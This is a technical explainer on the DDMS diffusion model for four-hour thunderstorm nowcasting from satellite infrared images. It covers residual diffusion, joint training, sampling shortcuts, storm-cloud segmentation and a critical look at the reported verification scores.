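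The DDMS team's own images show the same decline. The supplement to *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* displays the predictor's frames separately from the finished forecast and describes them as "increasingly blurry" as lead time grows. The team calls this output "average results", which is imprecise because the network was trained on absolute error, which favours the median. Nagashima and colleagues make the same slip when they write that the average minimises both squared and absolute error. Averages and medians both blur, so the frames fit either description, but the distinction affects how much the diffusion stage must add. For the pixel with a 40% chance of a storm, an average would give the diffusion stage a weak cloud at 248 K to cool by another 48 K, whereas the median would give it clear sky, to which it would have to add the whole storm.

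## How the diffusion model corrects the first forecast

By the fourth hour of a forecast, the predictor shows many storms as too warm or leaves them out. The diffusion stage generates a correction for each forecast image, a grid of temperature changes that should restore the cold core and sharp edge to a smooth patch of cloud. The exact location of that detail can't be determined from two hours of infrared images, so the diffusion stage has to generate a plausible version of it.

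During training, the diffusion network learns to identify the noise added to images, at every level from faint to overwhelming.

### Adding the noise

Let r_0 be the clean image and r_t the same image after t steps of added noise. In the predictor's equations, t counted satellite frames. Here it counts noise steps, and the weather stands still. Each step is

r_t = √(1 − β_t) r_{t−1} + √β_t ε

β_t is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. ε is a grid of random numbers, one for each pixel, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor in front of r_{t−1} shrinks the old image slightly to make room for the noise. If the pixel values have a variance of 1 before the step, they have a variance of (1 − β_t) + β_t afterwards, which is 1 again.

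Training would be slow if the program had to add noise hundreds of times to make one example. A second formula jumps straight to any step:

r_t = √ᾱ_t r_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. The jump works because independent normal noises add up to normal noise, and their variances add too. Take two steps with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The original image ends up multiplied by √(0.9 × 0.8), or √0.72. The second step shrinks the variance of the first step's noise from 0.1 to 0.08 and adds 0.2 of its own, which makes 0.28, exactly 1 − 0.72.

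The preprint *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* misprints this formula by putting the noise inside the square root, which can't be right because about half of the noise values are negative. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) print it correctly in *DiffCast*, an earlier paper on rain forecasting that shares several authors with the preprint.

DDMS uses 1,000 noise steps. In the most common schedule of that length, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. With that schedule, the clean image keeps 28% of its strength after 500 steps and 0.6% after 1,000, so the last image is almost entirely noise.

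### Finding the noise and removing it

The network receives the noisy image and the step number t, and it estimates the noise ε. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that the program really added. A perfect estimate would give back the clean image at once:

r_0 = (r_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε) / √ᾱ_t

The network's noise estimates are slightly wrong, and the size of the resulting error depends on the noise level. Suppose one unit stands for 50 K and a pixel's true value is −25 K, or −0.5. At ᾱ = 0.64, a noise value of 1 turns it into 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If the network estimates the noise at 0.9 instead of 1, the formula returns −0.425, or about −21 K, which is about 4 K off. At ᾱ = 0.01, where there is much more noise, the same mistake would put the answer off by about 50 K.

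For this reason, the standard method goes back one step at a time:

r_{t−1} = [r_t − β_t ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱ_t)] / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, z is fresh noise, and σ_t sets how much of it to add. Each step removes only a small part of the estimated noise. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image.

Removing the noise gradually also explains why the diffusion stage doesn't blur the forecast, even though its network is trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurry averages.

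The pixel from the last section has a 40% chance of a storm top at 200 K and a 60% chance of clear sky at 280 K. The predictor predicted clear sky, so the correction should be either −80 K or zero. The diffusion process starts from pure noise, where the network's best estimate of the correction is the average, −32 K. Stopping at that estimate would produce a blur, but the process moves only a short way towards it.

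Halfway through, at ᾱ = 0.5, the pixel's noisy value might be −1.0 on the scale used above. This value is more likely under a storm than under clear sky, so the chance of a storm is now 64% and the best estimate is −51 K. Near the end, at ᾱ = 0.9, a value of −1.4 would be almost impossible under clear sky, and the estimate reaches −80 K. With different starting noise, the pixel could have ended near zero. A well-trained model would produce the storm in about 40% of runs and clear sky in the rest, with hardly anything in between.

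In a real image, the network sets the values of neighbouring pixels together. Cold cloud appears in its training images as patches, not as isolated pixels scattered at random, so the network learns to produce patches.

### Generating only the residual

Adversarial training was used to cure blur before diffusion models were. In Ravuri and colleagues' radar system, one network makes forecasts and a second is trained to tell them from real images. The first improves by making forecasts that the second mistakes for real images. This gives sharp images, but the two networks have to stay roughly equal in skill, and the first may settle on a few kinds of image that reliably pass, a failure known as mode collapse. Chase, Haynes and colleagues (2025), in *Score-based diffusion nowcasting of GOES imagery*, add that ensembles (sets of forecasts from the same starting point) made this way tend to vary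 too little. A diffusion network is trained without a competing network, so its task stays the same throughout training, and the right answer to every example is available because the program added the noise itself.

Sharpness alone doesn't put a storm in the right place, though. The first diffusion models for rain generated each future image whole, and Yu and colleagues argue that this leaves too much to chance, with convincing rain in the wrong locations. In DiffCast they have an ordinary predictor forecast the general movement and use diffusion only for the residual, the difference between the observed image and the predictor's forecast of it:

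r = y − μ

where y is the observed image and μ is the predictor's. DDMS takes over this idea for infrared images. DiffCast came out in December 2023, four months before the DDMS preprint, and four of its eight authors (Yu Demin, Li Xutao, Ye Yunming and Dai Kuai) also worked on DDMS.

Yu and colleagues ran their main comparison on SEVIR, a collection of American storm events, using 25 minutes of radar images to forecast the next 100 minutes. One of their predictors was a ConvGRU, the same type that DDMS uses. They compared it with PreDiff and MCVD, two diffusion models that generate whole images, and with STRPM, a network that uses adversarial training. The table gives the critical success index (CSI) for single pixels (3 kilometres wide) and for blocks 16 pixels wide (48 kilometres).

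| Method | CSI, single pixels | CSI, 48 km blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ConvGRU alone | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| PreDiff (whole-image diffusion) | 0.230 | 0.403 |
| MCVD (whole-image diffusion) | 0.215 | 0.471 |
| STRPM (adversarial) | 0.251 | 0.496 |
| ConvGRU with residual diffusion | 0.277 | 0.546 |

The two whole-image models do worse than the blurry ConvGRU at single pixels but much better in large blocks, as one would expect if their storms are sharp but slightly misplaced. Adding residual diffusion improves the single-pixel score by 15% and the block score by 79%.

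But SEVIR was the most favourable of the four datasets. On radar images from France, Shanghai and Guangdong, the ConvGRU's single-pixel score rose by only 1.6% to 3.5%. In Guangdong, where the forecasts covered one hour, two of the other four predictors scored slightly lower with the diffusion stage than without it. The comparison with STRPM is also between two complete systems. Yu and colleagues didn't train the same predictor with an adversarial correction, so their table can't show how much of the advantage comes from diffusion.

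Better evidence for DDMS comes from Chase and colleagues at Colorado State University, who used infrared images from the American satellite GOES-16, in a band close to the one DDMS uses. They trained a conventional network to forecast the next image from recent ones, then built one diffusion model that generated the whole image and another that generated the conventional network's residual. For forecasts of up to three hours, the residual version's typical error was one to two kelvin lower than those of the other diffusion models, the conventional network and a forecast that repeated the latest image. They used only daytime scenes, but generating the residual seems sound for satellite images as well as for radar.

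### How the motion encoder guides the correction

From noise alone, a diffusion model would generate a realistic residual, but not one that matches the present weather. It also needs information about that weather, which modellers call a condition. Chase and colleagues gave their network the two latest satellite images alongside the noisy one. This sharply reduced the network's errors, especially when strong noise left almost nothing visible in the noisy image.

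A separate network in DDMS, the motion encoder, turns the predictor's forecast into grids of features describing where the clouds are and how they are moving. The denoising network uses these grids when it estimates the noise, so it can place a colder core inside a patch of cloud that the predictor has forecast.

The corresponding part of DiffCast, GlobalNet, reads the predicted frames in order with ConvGRU layers at four levels of detail. Yu and colleagues tested DiffCast without GlobalNet on the SEVIR data, using three predictors. With SimVP, a network that outputs all its frames at once, the single-pixel CSI dropped from 0.308 to 0.272. With Earthformer, it dropped from 0.282 to 0.256, barely above the 0.251 that Earthformer scored with no diffusion stage. The drop was smaller with PhyDnet. At least for rain, a good part of the diffusion stage's benefit at single pixels depends on this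 guidance.

A weakness of guiding the diffusion stage with a forecast is that the motion encoder's only information about the future comes from the predictor. If the predictor puts a storm cluster over the wrong province, the encoder's output will repeat the error, and the diffusion stage is likely to sharpen the cluster there.

### Training the two parts together

In each round of DDMS's training, the predictor makes a forecast for one training sequence, and the program subtracts it from what the satellite observed to get the residuals. The program then draws a random step number between 1 and 1,000 and uses the one-step formula to add the matching amount of noise to the residuals. The motion encoder takes the forecast as input, and the denoising network estimates the noise.

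The round produces both the predictor's mean absolute error and an error in the estimated noise. The team adds them into a single loss, using a weight of 10 to balance them, and the program adjusts all the networks to reduce that loss. One error measures differences between images and the other measures differences between noise values, so their sizes aren't comparable, and the weight doesn't mean that one matters ten times as much as the other. Yu and colleagues gave the two errors equal weights in DiffCast.

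Yu and colleagues used the SEVIR data to compare joint training of the predictor and diffusion stage with a simpler method, which trains the predictor first, freezes it, and then trains the diffusion stage on its residuals. SimVP alone had a single-pixel CSI of 0.266. Adding a diffusion stage to a frozen SimVP raised this only to 0.274, while training both together raised it to 0.308. In 48-kilometre blocks, the frozen version achieved most of the improvement, raising CSI from 0.345 to 0.542, compared with 0.568 for joint training.

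Most of the improvement in large blocks comes from adding a diffusion stage, while most of the improvement at single pixels comes from training the parts together. Yu and colleagues call joint training "absolutely better", which slightly overstates the result, because with PhyDnet the frozen version scored higher in large blocks, at 0.547 against 0.530 for joint training.

Joint training can help because the residual depends on the predictor's output. Training to reduce the error in the estimated noise therefore adjusts the predictor too, and the predictor can learn to leave residuals that are easier to generate. Absolute error still pushes the predictor's blurred forecast towards the median, but the noise error also affects it, so the forecast won't be exactly the median.

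The predictor, SimVP, needs to be trained on its own error as well as the noise error. When Yu and colleagues trained SimVP and the diffusion stage on the noise error alone, the CSI fell to 0.243, lower than for SimVP without diffusion. SimVP then contributed very little and the "residual" became nearly the whole image, which brought back the misplaced rain.

Training DDMS took about 30 days on eight RTX A6000 graphics cards, equivalent to about 5,760 hours on a single card. At their maximum power of 300 watts each, the cards alone would have used about 1,700 kilowatt-hours. A university laboratory can manage this, but with each training run taking a month, it can try few alternatives. Chase and colleagues needed about five days on one newer processor for each of their two full-resolution diffusion models, which forecast a single image 10 minutes ahead.

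### From noise to forecast in 200 steps

DDMS first runs the predictor, which produces 16 images, and the motion encoder reads them. For each image, DDMS generates a grid of random noise, and the denoising network turns it into a residual. DDMS then scales the residual and adds it to that image.

Following all 1,000 steps back would mean denoising 16,000 frames for one forecast. DDMS uses a shortcut called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) to do it in 200 steps, which brings the number down to 3,200. At each step, DDIM uses the estimated noise to calculate what the clean residual would be, r̂_0. It then mixes the two again at a lower noise level s:

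r_s = √ᾱ_s r̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) ε̂

This is the one-step formula with estimates in place of the true values. Since it holds for any s, the program can go directly from step 1,000 to step 995. The network needs no retraining because it was already trained on every noise level. DiffCast uses the same shortcut with 250 steps.

Chase and colleagues describe the same kind of movement more simply, for a version of diffusion that measures noise by its standard deviation. Going from a noise level of 3 to 2 removes a third of the noise, so the image moves a third of the way towards the network's current estimate of the clean image. Longer jumps save time but rely more on estimates from very noisy images.

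Even 200 steps is a lot for a forecast that becomes less useful with each minute of delay. Chase and colleagues started with the same type of diffusion model as DDMS but dropped it because it needed too much computing for a forecasting service on their hardware.

### A weaker correction at longer lead times

DDMS doesn't apply the residual at full strength throughout the forecast. In the June 2025 revision of the preprint, *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, each generated residual gets a weight that falls along a cosine curve from 1.0 at the start of the forecast to 0.6 at the end. The finished image for frame i is

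ŷ_i = μ_i + w_i r̂_i

where μ_i is the predictor's image, r̂_i is the generated residual and w_i is the weight.

If the predictor forecasts 230 K for a pixel and the diffusion stage generates a residual of −25 K, the result at full weight is 205 K, cold enough to meet the team's 210 K storm threshold. At a weight of 0.6, the residual shrinks to −15 K and the result is 215 K, which is too warm. Because the weight is lower late in the forecast, the same two outputs can indicate a storm early on but only ordinary high cloud at the end.

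This schedule seems backwards. Yu and colleagues point out that residuals grow with lead time because uncertainty does. The predictor's output therefore needs the largest corrections at the end of the forecast, where DDMS limits them most.

This is probably because late corrections are also the least reliable. For the pixel with a 40% chance of a storm, the predictor's clear sky has an expected absolute error of 32 K. A full-strength correction adds a storm in 40% of runs and raises the error to 38.4 K, because many of those storms appear when the real sky is clear. At a weight of 0.6, the error is about 36 K, but the added storm is at 232 K instead of 200 K. This intermediate temperature matches neither a storm nor clear sky, much like the blur that the diffusion stage is supposed to remove.

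If a storm top will really be at 200 K and the predictor gives it a temperature of μ, the last frame shows 0.4μ + 120 K even when the diffusion stage generates the residual perfectly. That is 210 K or colder only if μ is 225 K or colder. By the fourth hour, the diffusion stage can therefore deepen a storm that the predictor has partly forecast, but it can hardly create one where the predictor shows clear sky. The network that later marks storm cloud may still detect some of the missed storms if it accepts slightly warmer patches with the right shape.

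The schedule of weights, including the 0.6, looks like a compromise between sharp images and false storms, with values chosen because they worked. The aim was probably not just to minimize squared error. For that, the best weight would equal the correlation between the generated residual and the true one, assuming both average zero and have the same variance. The starting weight of 1.0 would then require a perfect correction, which no one expects.

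### Is cloud motion a diffusion process?

The DDMS team says it chose a diffusion model because cloud motion "can be regarded as a physical diffusion process". Meteorological Technology International repeated this idea, reporting that the model uses diffusion to simulate the random movement of evolving convective clouds.

In physical diffusion, the random motion of molecules spreads a drop of ink through still water and evens out differences in concentration. Diffusion models took their name and some of their mathematics from this process because adding small random changes to pixel values resembles the random motion of particles. The comparison applies only to the noise added to the images, not to the clouds in them.

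In DDMS the noise steps all apply to a single frame, so going from step 1,000 to step 0 doesn't move the forecast forward in time. Chase and colleagues warn that the symbol t can lead readers to confuse the two. The noise also affects each pixel independently and carries nothing from one place to another. A real cloud field doesn't turn into random speckle over four hours, and a growing storm does the opposite of diffusing, since it draws in moist air from a wide area and concentrates the upward motion in a narrow column. An old anvil thinning out at the edges is closer to diffusion, although wind causes much of the thinning.

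The method needs many examples of residuals, future residuals that resemble those examples, and a conditioning input with information about the present case. It does not need this physics. The same equations can generate photographs of faces, which do not form by diffusion.

A more defensible claim is that part of a storm's development can't be predicted from the available images, and that a forecast should represent this part with something random. DiffCast makes roughly this argument when it separates a general trend from local variation. But the residual combines true chaos with the effects of humidity that the satellite can't measure and mistakes that a better network would avoid, so it isn't a natural category of weather. It also depends on the predictor. Yu and colleagues ran five predictors on the same storms, and each would have left different residuals. A forecaster can judge whether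 DDMS works from its test scores, which don't depend on the comparison with ink.

### One forecast from many possible ones

Because the diffusion stage starts from random noise, running it again on the same satellite images gives a different forecast. The differences should be small where the images leave little doubt and large where they leave a lot. Twenty runs could form an ensemble, and if a district lay under storm cloud in eight of them, the system could report a 40% chance. (Forecasters would first have to check that storms do occur in about 40% of such cases.)

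Chase and colleagues produced ten versions of each forecast, each from a different noise grid. The spread among the ten correlated well with the error, so a forecaster could have used it to judge how much to trust the forecast.

DDMS issues a single forecast. Its sampling procedure draws one grid of noise per frame, and the preprint reports no ensemble or probabilities. The Standard says the random branch is there "for calibration", which usually means making forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. Since DDMS gives no probabilities, the word can only mean correction here.

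A single run doesn't show how likely a storm is, so a storm that would appear in 95 runs out of 100 looks the same on the finished map as one that would appear in 40. A single run can also score lower than a forecast based on the probabilities. If 100 pixels each have a 40% chance of a storm, one random run would forecast storms at about 40 of them and get about 16 right by chance, with 24 misses and 24 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.25. That is better than the predictor's clear sky, which would score 0, but forecasting a storm at all 100 pixels would score 0.40. With an ensemble, a weather service could see the 40% chance and decide whether it was enough for a warning, and an airport might reasonably decide differently from a school.

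If each frame has separate noise, an uncertain storm could appear in the forecast at 3 hours, vanish at 3 hours 15 minutes and return at 3 hours 30 minutes. DiffCast reduces this risk by generating several frames together and giving the network the previous group's residuals when it generates the next group.

Turning DDMS into an ensemble system would require more computing but no retraining. The predictor and the motion encoder would still run only once, since their output doesn't depend on the noise, but producing ten versions of the forecast would require denoising 32,000 frames instead of 3,200.

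## How storm clouds are identified in the forecast images

The diffusion stage produces 16 images of forecast temperature. To turn them into a storm map, DDMS has to identify which of the cold patches are storms. Meteorological Technology International reports that DDMS does this with semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category. The two categories here are convective cloud and everything else.

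### The 210 K rule

DDMS uses a trained network to identify storm clouds in the forecast images. The simplest way to find storms in an infrared image is to mark every pixel colder than a fixed limit, which is 210 K (−63 °C) in *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*. This limit is useful for assessing a single pixel, but it detects storms poorly.

The rule finds storms late. Over ground at 30 °C, a cloud has to grow about 14 kilometres tall before its top cools to 210 K. A top rising at 5 metres per second takes about half an hour to get there from the height where water freezes. Many storm cells last little longer than that, and by then radar may already show heavy rain. A system that waited for 210 K would lose much of the early warning, which is the main reason for using a satellite.

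Some storms never get as cold as 210 K. In the standard atmosphere, a rough average for the middle latitudes, the temperature stops falling at a height of 11 kilometres, where it is about 217 K. A storm that spreads out at that height would never pass the test. *MCSDNet* (2024), which describes another storm detector for FengYun-4A images, uses limits of 215 to 225 K for large storm clusters in southern China and notes that limits there are generally lower than elsewhere. So 210 K looks too strict for such clusters even in the part of the country where they are coldest.

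A warmer temperature limit includes cloud unrelated to storms. Limits of 240 to 258 K are also in use. Over ground at 30 °C, a cloud top reaches 258 K at only 7 kilometres, a common height for the layered cloud of a weather front. A temperature limit also cannot distinguish an old anvil from an active storm core that is equally cold.

The error rate of such rules is hard to estimate. Satellites have imaged clouds in this part of the infrared for more than 40 years, but Kotarba and Wojciechowska (2025) describe their study, *Satellite-based detection of deep-convective clouds*, as the first global validation of the infrared methods they tested.

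### How experts made the training labels

The network learns what a storm looks like from images in which experts at the National Satellite Meteorological Center have marked the storms. To mark them, the experts used infrared images, visible-light images, radar maps and twelve written rules, which are listed in the preprint's supplement.

The visible images and radar maps help where infrared is ambiguous. In visible light, the top of a growing storm is bright and seems to bubble, while an old anvil looks smoother. Radar shows whether there is rain or ice underneath. But visible images exist only by day, and radar doesn't reach the open sea. An expert labeling a storm far out over the South China Sea at night had little more than the infrared image and the rules, so those labels are probably less reliable than labels for Guangdong at noon.

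One rule gives a size range for convective cloud. A range like this helps exclude single cold pixels, which may be scraps of high cloud, and the cloud bands of weather fronts, which can be more than 1,000 kilometres long.

Another rule is that a storm cloud should have clear boundaries. The side of a growing storm is thick cloud almost to its edge, so the temperature changes abruptly there. An anvil thins out gradually, so its edge looks soft. EUMeTrain's *Cloud Structure In Satellite Images*, a training resource for forecasters, shows the sharp edges of storm cells developing over France in August 2004, in an image at 10.8 micrometres, the centre of the band that DDMS uses. The edge is less useful once an anvil has spread over the storm. EUMeTrain notes that the storm cores stay identifiable inside the spreading ice cloud in a June 1999 image of eastern Europe, but that is a colour image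 combining several bands. An expert with a visible image can use that kind of information, but a network that receives only band 12 can't.

Under the rules, the experts also look for falling temperature, since a cooling cloud top is usually rising. But when a storm moves in, a pixel can go from warm ground to cold storm top in 15 minutes without the storm growing. To account for this movement, *MAGPIE-Net* traces each cloud back along its path and compares its temperature with what it was earlier. A person looking through a sequence of images can do much the same by eye.

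The rules include a warning that identification is not very reliable over the Tibetan Plateau. The ground there averages about 4,500 metres above sea level and can cool below −20 °C (253 K) on a winter night. That is colder than the tops of many growing clouds over the lowlands, and cold enough to meet a 258 K limit for identifying storm clouds even when the sky is clear. Weather radars are also sparse in the west of the plateau, so experts often can't check the identification. DDMS still produces a storm map for the plateau, and it looks as certain as the map for the coast.

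### From temperatures to a storm map

The network trained on these labels is a U-Net. Like the predictor, it has an encoder, a decoder and skip connections, but it has no memory, so it processes each forecast frame separately.

On the coarse grids, each filter covers a large area, so the network can respond to whether a cold patch is compact or part of a long band. The fine grids supply the position of the edge. The last layer combines the two into a single number, a, for each pixel, and the usual formula

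p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

turns it into a probability. If a is 2, the probability of storm cloud is 0.88, and if a is −2, it is 0.12. The program then marks every pixel above a cutoff, typically 0.5.

In training, the standard penalty is −ln p for a pixel that the experts marked as storm and −ln(1 − p) for any other pixel, where p is the storm probability that the network outputs. An output of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 if the pixel is a storm and 2.3 if it isn't. This penalty can work poorly because storms cover so little of the map. If they occupy 2% of the pixels, a network that never marks a storm still classifies 98% of the pixels correctly. One remedy, called focal loss, multiplies each penalty by the square of the probability that the network gave to the wrong answer. A pixel that the network gets right with 90% confidence then counts for a hundredth as much as before, so training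 concentrates on the difficult pixels.

The U-Net uses the surroundings of each pixel, so it can in principle fix both faults of the 210 K rule. For example, it could mark a compact, sharp-edged patch of cloud at 220 K and ignore a smooth sheet of cloud at 205 K.

The detector can't use the rule about falling temperature because it sees only one frame. *Tools for Extracting Spatio-Temporal Patterns in Meteorological Image Sequences* (2022) points out that a drop in temperature is visible only in a sequence of images, and that a bubbling cloud top also stands out much more in a sequence than in a single image. The experts therefore had information that the detector lacks. Suppose that 70% of the patches with a certain appearance were active storms, which the experts recognised because they were cooling, and the other 30% were old anvils. The detector can at best give every such patch a probability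 of 0.7, so it marks them all as storms, including the anvils.

Other teams give their detectors several images at once. *MCSDNet* takes six frames, half an hour apart. The U-Nets in *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (2022) forecast convection one hour ahead from 21 images taken by the Japanese satellite Himawari-8, covering seven bands at three times. The DDMS team could have done something similar with the 16 consecutive frames in each forecast. But the diffusion stage starts each frame from its own random noise, so some of the cooling between two forecast frames could be caused by that noise.

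### How a few degrees can change the map

A temperature error that would hardly matter in most weather forecasts can add or remove a storm here. Under the 210 K rule, for example, a storm with a cloud top at 207 K is missing from the map if the forecast puts it at 212 K. Suppose the forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 K. A pixel at 207 K then has a 27% chance of being forecast above 210 K, compared with 2% for a pixel at 200 K.

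A temperature error changes more of the map when the temperature rises gradually at the edge of the storm. For example, a round storm might have a radius of 10 pixels, or 40 kilometres, in a forecast that is 5 K too warm everywhere but otherwise perfect. If the temperature rises by 10 K per pixel at the edge, the storm's radius on the map shrinks by half a pixel and the CSI is 0.90. If the storm fades into an anvil at 1 K per pixel, the radius shrinks by 5 pixels and the CSI drops to 0.25.

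The U-Net should cope better with errors in single pixels, because it also uses the neighbouring pixels. It is probably more vulnerable to errors that affect a whole patch. The experts labelled real images, where growing storms have sharp edges, but storms in the predictor's later frames have soft edges. A detector that has learned to rely on sharp edges could miss a blurred storm even where the temperature is about right.

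The diffusion stage helps detection by making the frames look more like the images the detector was trained on, but it also makes misplaced storms look realistic. The detector doesn't receive the satellite's earlier images, so it can't tell whether a storm follows from them or was generated by chance in the diffusion stage.

### What counts as an observed storm in the tests

The DDMS team scores a forecast map by comparing it with a map of the storms that occurred. The CSI depends on the second map, but the June 2025 revision of the preprint is unclear about how the team made it. The definition of the score refers only to "target" storms. A note on the data mentions "labeled convection data" for the test set, which could mean labels that the experts drew or that the U-Net produced from the observed images.

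The storm labels for the test data seem more likely to have come from the U-Net than from experts. The test data come from 2022 and 2023, and at one image every 15 minutes, two years contain about 70,000 images. If an expert needed half an hour to outline every storm in one image, which covers 20 million square kilometres, labelling them all would take about 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. Experts could have labelled a small selection, but for anything larger the practical method is to run the U-Net on the observed images as well as the forecast ones.

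In that case, the CSI compares two outputs of the same network, one from a forecast image and one from the real image of the same moment. DDMS has no access to the later image when it makes the forecast, so the test isn't circular. To score well, DDMS has to predict where cold, storm-like cloud will be up to four hours later. But the score doesn't penalize mistakes that the detector makes in both images. An old anvil that it marks as a storm in both counts as a hit, and a young storm that it misses in both doesn't count.

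Suppose the detector marks 100 pixels in the real image, of which 70 are active storm, and misses another 20 storm pixels. A forecast also marks 100 pixels, and 60 of them match the detector's map. Its CSI is 60 / 140, or 0.43. If 42 of those 60 matches are active storm, in line with the detector's usual 70%, and the forecast marks no other storm pixels, its CSI against the real storms is 42 / 148, or 0.28. A better detector would narrow the gap between the two scores, but readers can't calculate the gap from the published score alone.

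The detector's mistakes matter less for comparing DDMS with other methods than for judging its absolute accuracy. If every method's images go through the same detector, its mistakes affect them all, though perhaps not equally. A detector trained on sharp images puts methods that produce blurry ones at a disadvantage, and a forecaster using such a method could recover part of the difference by lowering the cutoff. Some of the advantage of DDMS over blurrier systems could therefore come from how well its images suit the detector.

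Expert labels would avoid comparing a network with itself, but they would still describe cloud rather than damage on the ground. According to *MCSDNet*, convective cloud typically has a radar echo strength above 25 dBZ. A common formula converts 25 dBZ to only about 1.3 millimetres of rain an hour. *MAGPIE-Net* adds that the rain can separate from the cloud-top features as a storm grows and moves. A perfect map of convective cloud could therefore include places with light rain or none, which limits how far the score can be used to judge rainstorm warnings.

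Independent measurements are available for part of the DDMS area. *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* takes its observed storms from a separate algorithm called SL3D and counts only pixels within 100 kilometres of a radar, where coverage is good enough to detect convection. Covering the whole DDMS area to that standard would take more than 600 radars, even with no overlap between them, and much of the area is open sea. But the DDMS team could run the same check over eastern China, where radars are dense. FengYun-4A also carries a lightning detector, which could provide a check where no radar reaches.

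## How accurate the forecasts are

The DDMS team tested the system on satellite images from May to August of 2022 and 2023. The training images end in 2021, so none of the test storms appear in them. Satellite images taken 15 minutes apart are nearly identical. If the team had instead picked test images at random from the training years, most would have had near-copies in the training data, and a network could have scored well partly by memorising those copies.

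The test months contain 246 days and cover the main storm season in much of the region. The team scored the forecast maps of convective cloud against maps of the cloud present at the time, which most likely came from the same detector. It also ran four existing methods on the same test data as baselines. These were persistence, pySTEPS, PredRNN-v2 and NowcastNet, according to *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*.

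### The four baselines

Persistence copies the latest satellite image into every frame of the forecast. This works surprisingly well for the first half hour, because a large cluster of storms still covers much of the same ground. A system has to beat persistence to show that it has learned something useful about how clouds move or grow.

pySTEPS is a free, open-source program for extrapolation, so it moves the existing clouds along. As Ravuri and colleagues explain, programs of this kind also add random changes to the motion and intensity, which lets them produce an ensemble.

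PredRNN-v2 is a recurrent network that computer scientists designed to predict video. Like the first stage of DDMS, it processes the images one at a time. Each layer keeps its own memory from frame to frame. A second memory passes up through all the layers and returns to the bottom layer for the next frame, so the network can combine fine detail with broad patterns. It is trained on pixel errors and has no generative stage, so its forecasts blur for the same reason as the DDMS predictor's.

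NowcastNet was designed to forecast rain from radar, so its score in this test on infrared images doesn't show how well it does that job. One network estimates where the rain will move and where it will strengthen or weaken, and a second, adversarially trained network adds fine detail. Radar shows rain as patches on a blank background, but an infrared image has a temperature at every pixel, including those over bare ground, which warms and cools through the day.

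### How to score a storm map

Every pixel of a forecast map falls into one of four groups. A hit is a pixel with storm cloud in both the forecast and the observation. A miss has storm cloud only in the observation, and a false alarm has it only in the forecast. The remaining pixels have no storm cloud in either. The team's main scores use the first three counts:

POD = hits / (hits + misses)

FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

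CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The probability of detection (POD) is the share of observed storm pixels that were forecast. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of forecast storm pixels where no storm was observed.

For example, a map might have 10,000 pixels, 200 of them with storm cloud. A forecast marks 180 pixels as storm cloud and gets 110 right, which leaves 90 misses and 70 false alarms. The probability of detection (POD) is 110 / 200, or 0.55. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is 70 / 180, or 0.39. The critical success index (CSI) is 110 / (110 + 90 + 70), or 0.41.

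A forecast could get a perfect POD by marking the whole map as storm, or a perfect FAR by marking only the pixel where a storm is most certain. Both forecasts would have a low CSI. If 200 of the map's 10,000 pixels are storm, marking the whole map would give a CSI of 200 / 10,000, or 0.02, and marking a single correct pixel would give 1 / 200, or 0.005.

None of the three scores takes distance into account. A false alarm 8 kilometres from a storm counts as much as one 800 kilometres away, although a forecaster would hardly call the first an error.

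### The scores for June 2022

The June 2025 revision of the preprint gives a full set of scores for June 2022, comparing forecasts with observations pixel by pixel at 4-kilometre resolution. It lists the scores with and without the weights that shrink the diffusion stage's correction at longer lead times.

| June 2022, single pixels | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the weights | 0.506 | 0.398 | 0.399 |
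| Without the weights | 0.518 | 0.471 | 0.381 |

With the weights, DDMS forecast about half of the storm cloud that the satellite later observed, and about 60% of the storm cloud it forecast appeared where predicted. The forecasts are therefore useful for a region but unreliable for a specific location.

A forecast that gets the size and shape of a square storm 40 kilometres wide exactly right, but puts it 17 kilometres too far east, has a CSI of 0.4. For a square cluster 100 kilometres wide, an error of 43 kilometres gives the same score. Real forecasts also get the sizes wrong and miss some storms altogether, so these distances don't describe DDMS's typical position error.

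The weights improve the CSI almost entirely by reducing false alarms. Based on the published POD and FAR, they reduce false alarms from about 461 to about 335 for every 1,000 observed storm pixels, while hits fall slightly, from 518 to 506.

The weights also make the forecast storms too small or too few. DDMS marked about 98% as many storm pixels as the satellite observed without the weights, but only 84% with them, as expected from a weaker correction. A weather service that worries more about missed storms than false alarms might reasonably prefer the version without the weights, despite its lower CSI.

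The weights raise the CSI by 4.7%, about as much as DDMS's lead over its closest competitor. If the team chose the final weight of 0.6 by comparing scores on the test months, those scores would slightly overstate DDMS's accuracy. Choosing the weight on a separate year of data would avoid this.

### How good is the fourth hour?

The scores for June 2022 are averages over short and long lead times. Forecasting the cloud 15 minutes ahead is much easier than forecasting it four hours ahead, so the average makes the forecasts for the fourth hour look better than they are. The June 2025 revision plots the CSI against lead time but prints no value for the fourth hour alone.

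The printed averages do contain a clue. For any single set of counts, the three scores obey an exact rule:

1 / CSI = 1 / POD + 1 / (1 − FAR) − 1

The weighted version's POD and FAR give a CSI of 0.379, but the reported value is 0.399. The difference is too large to be a rounding error. The team probably calculated the CSI separately for different maps or lead times and then averaged the results.

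Averaging produces a difference in this direction because the CSI rises faster than the other scores as forecasts get better. Suppose the POD and 1 − FAR are both 0.8 early in the forecast and both 0.3 late in the forecast. The CSI is then 0.67 early and 0.18 late, for an average of 0.42. Averaging the POD and 1 − FAR first gives 0.55 for each, and a CSI of only 0.38. The difference is larger when the quality of the forecast varies more.

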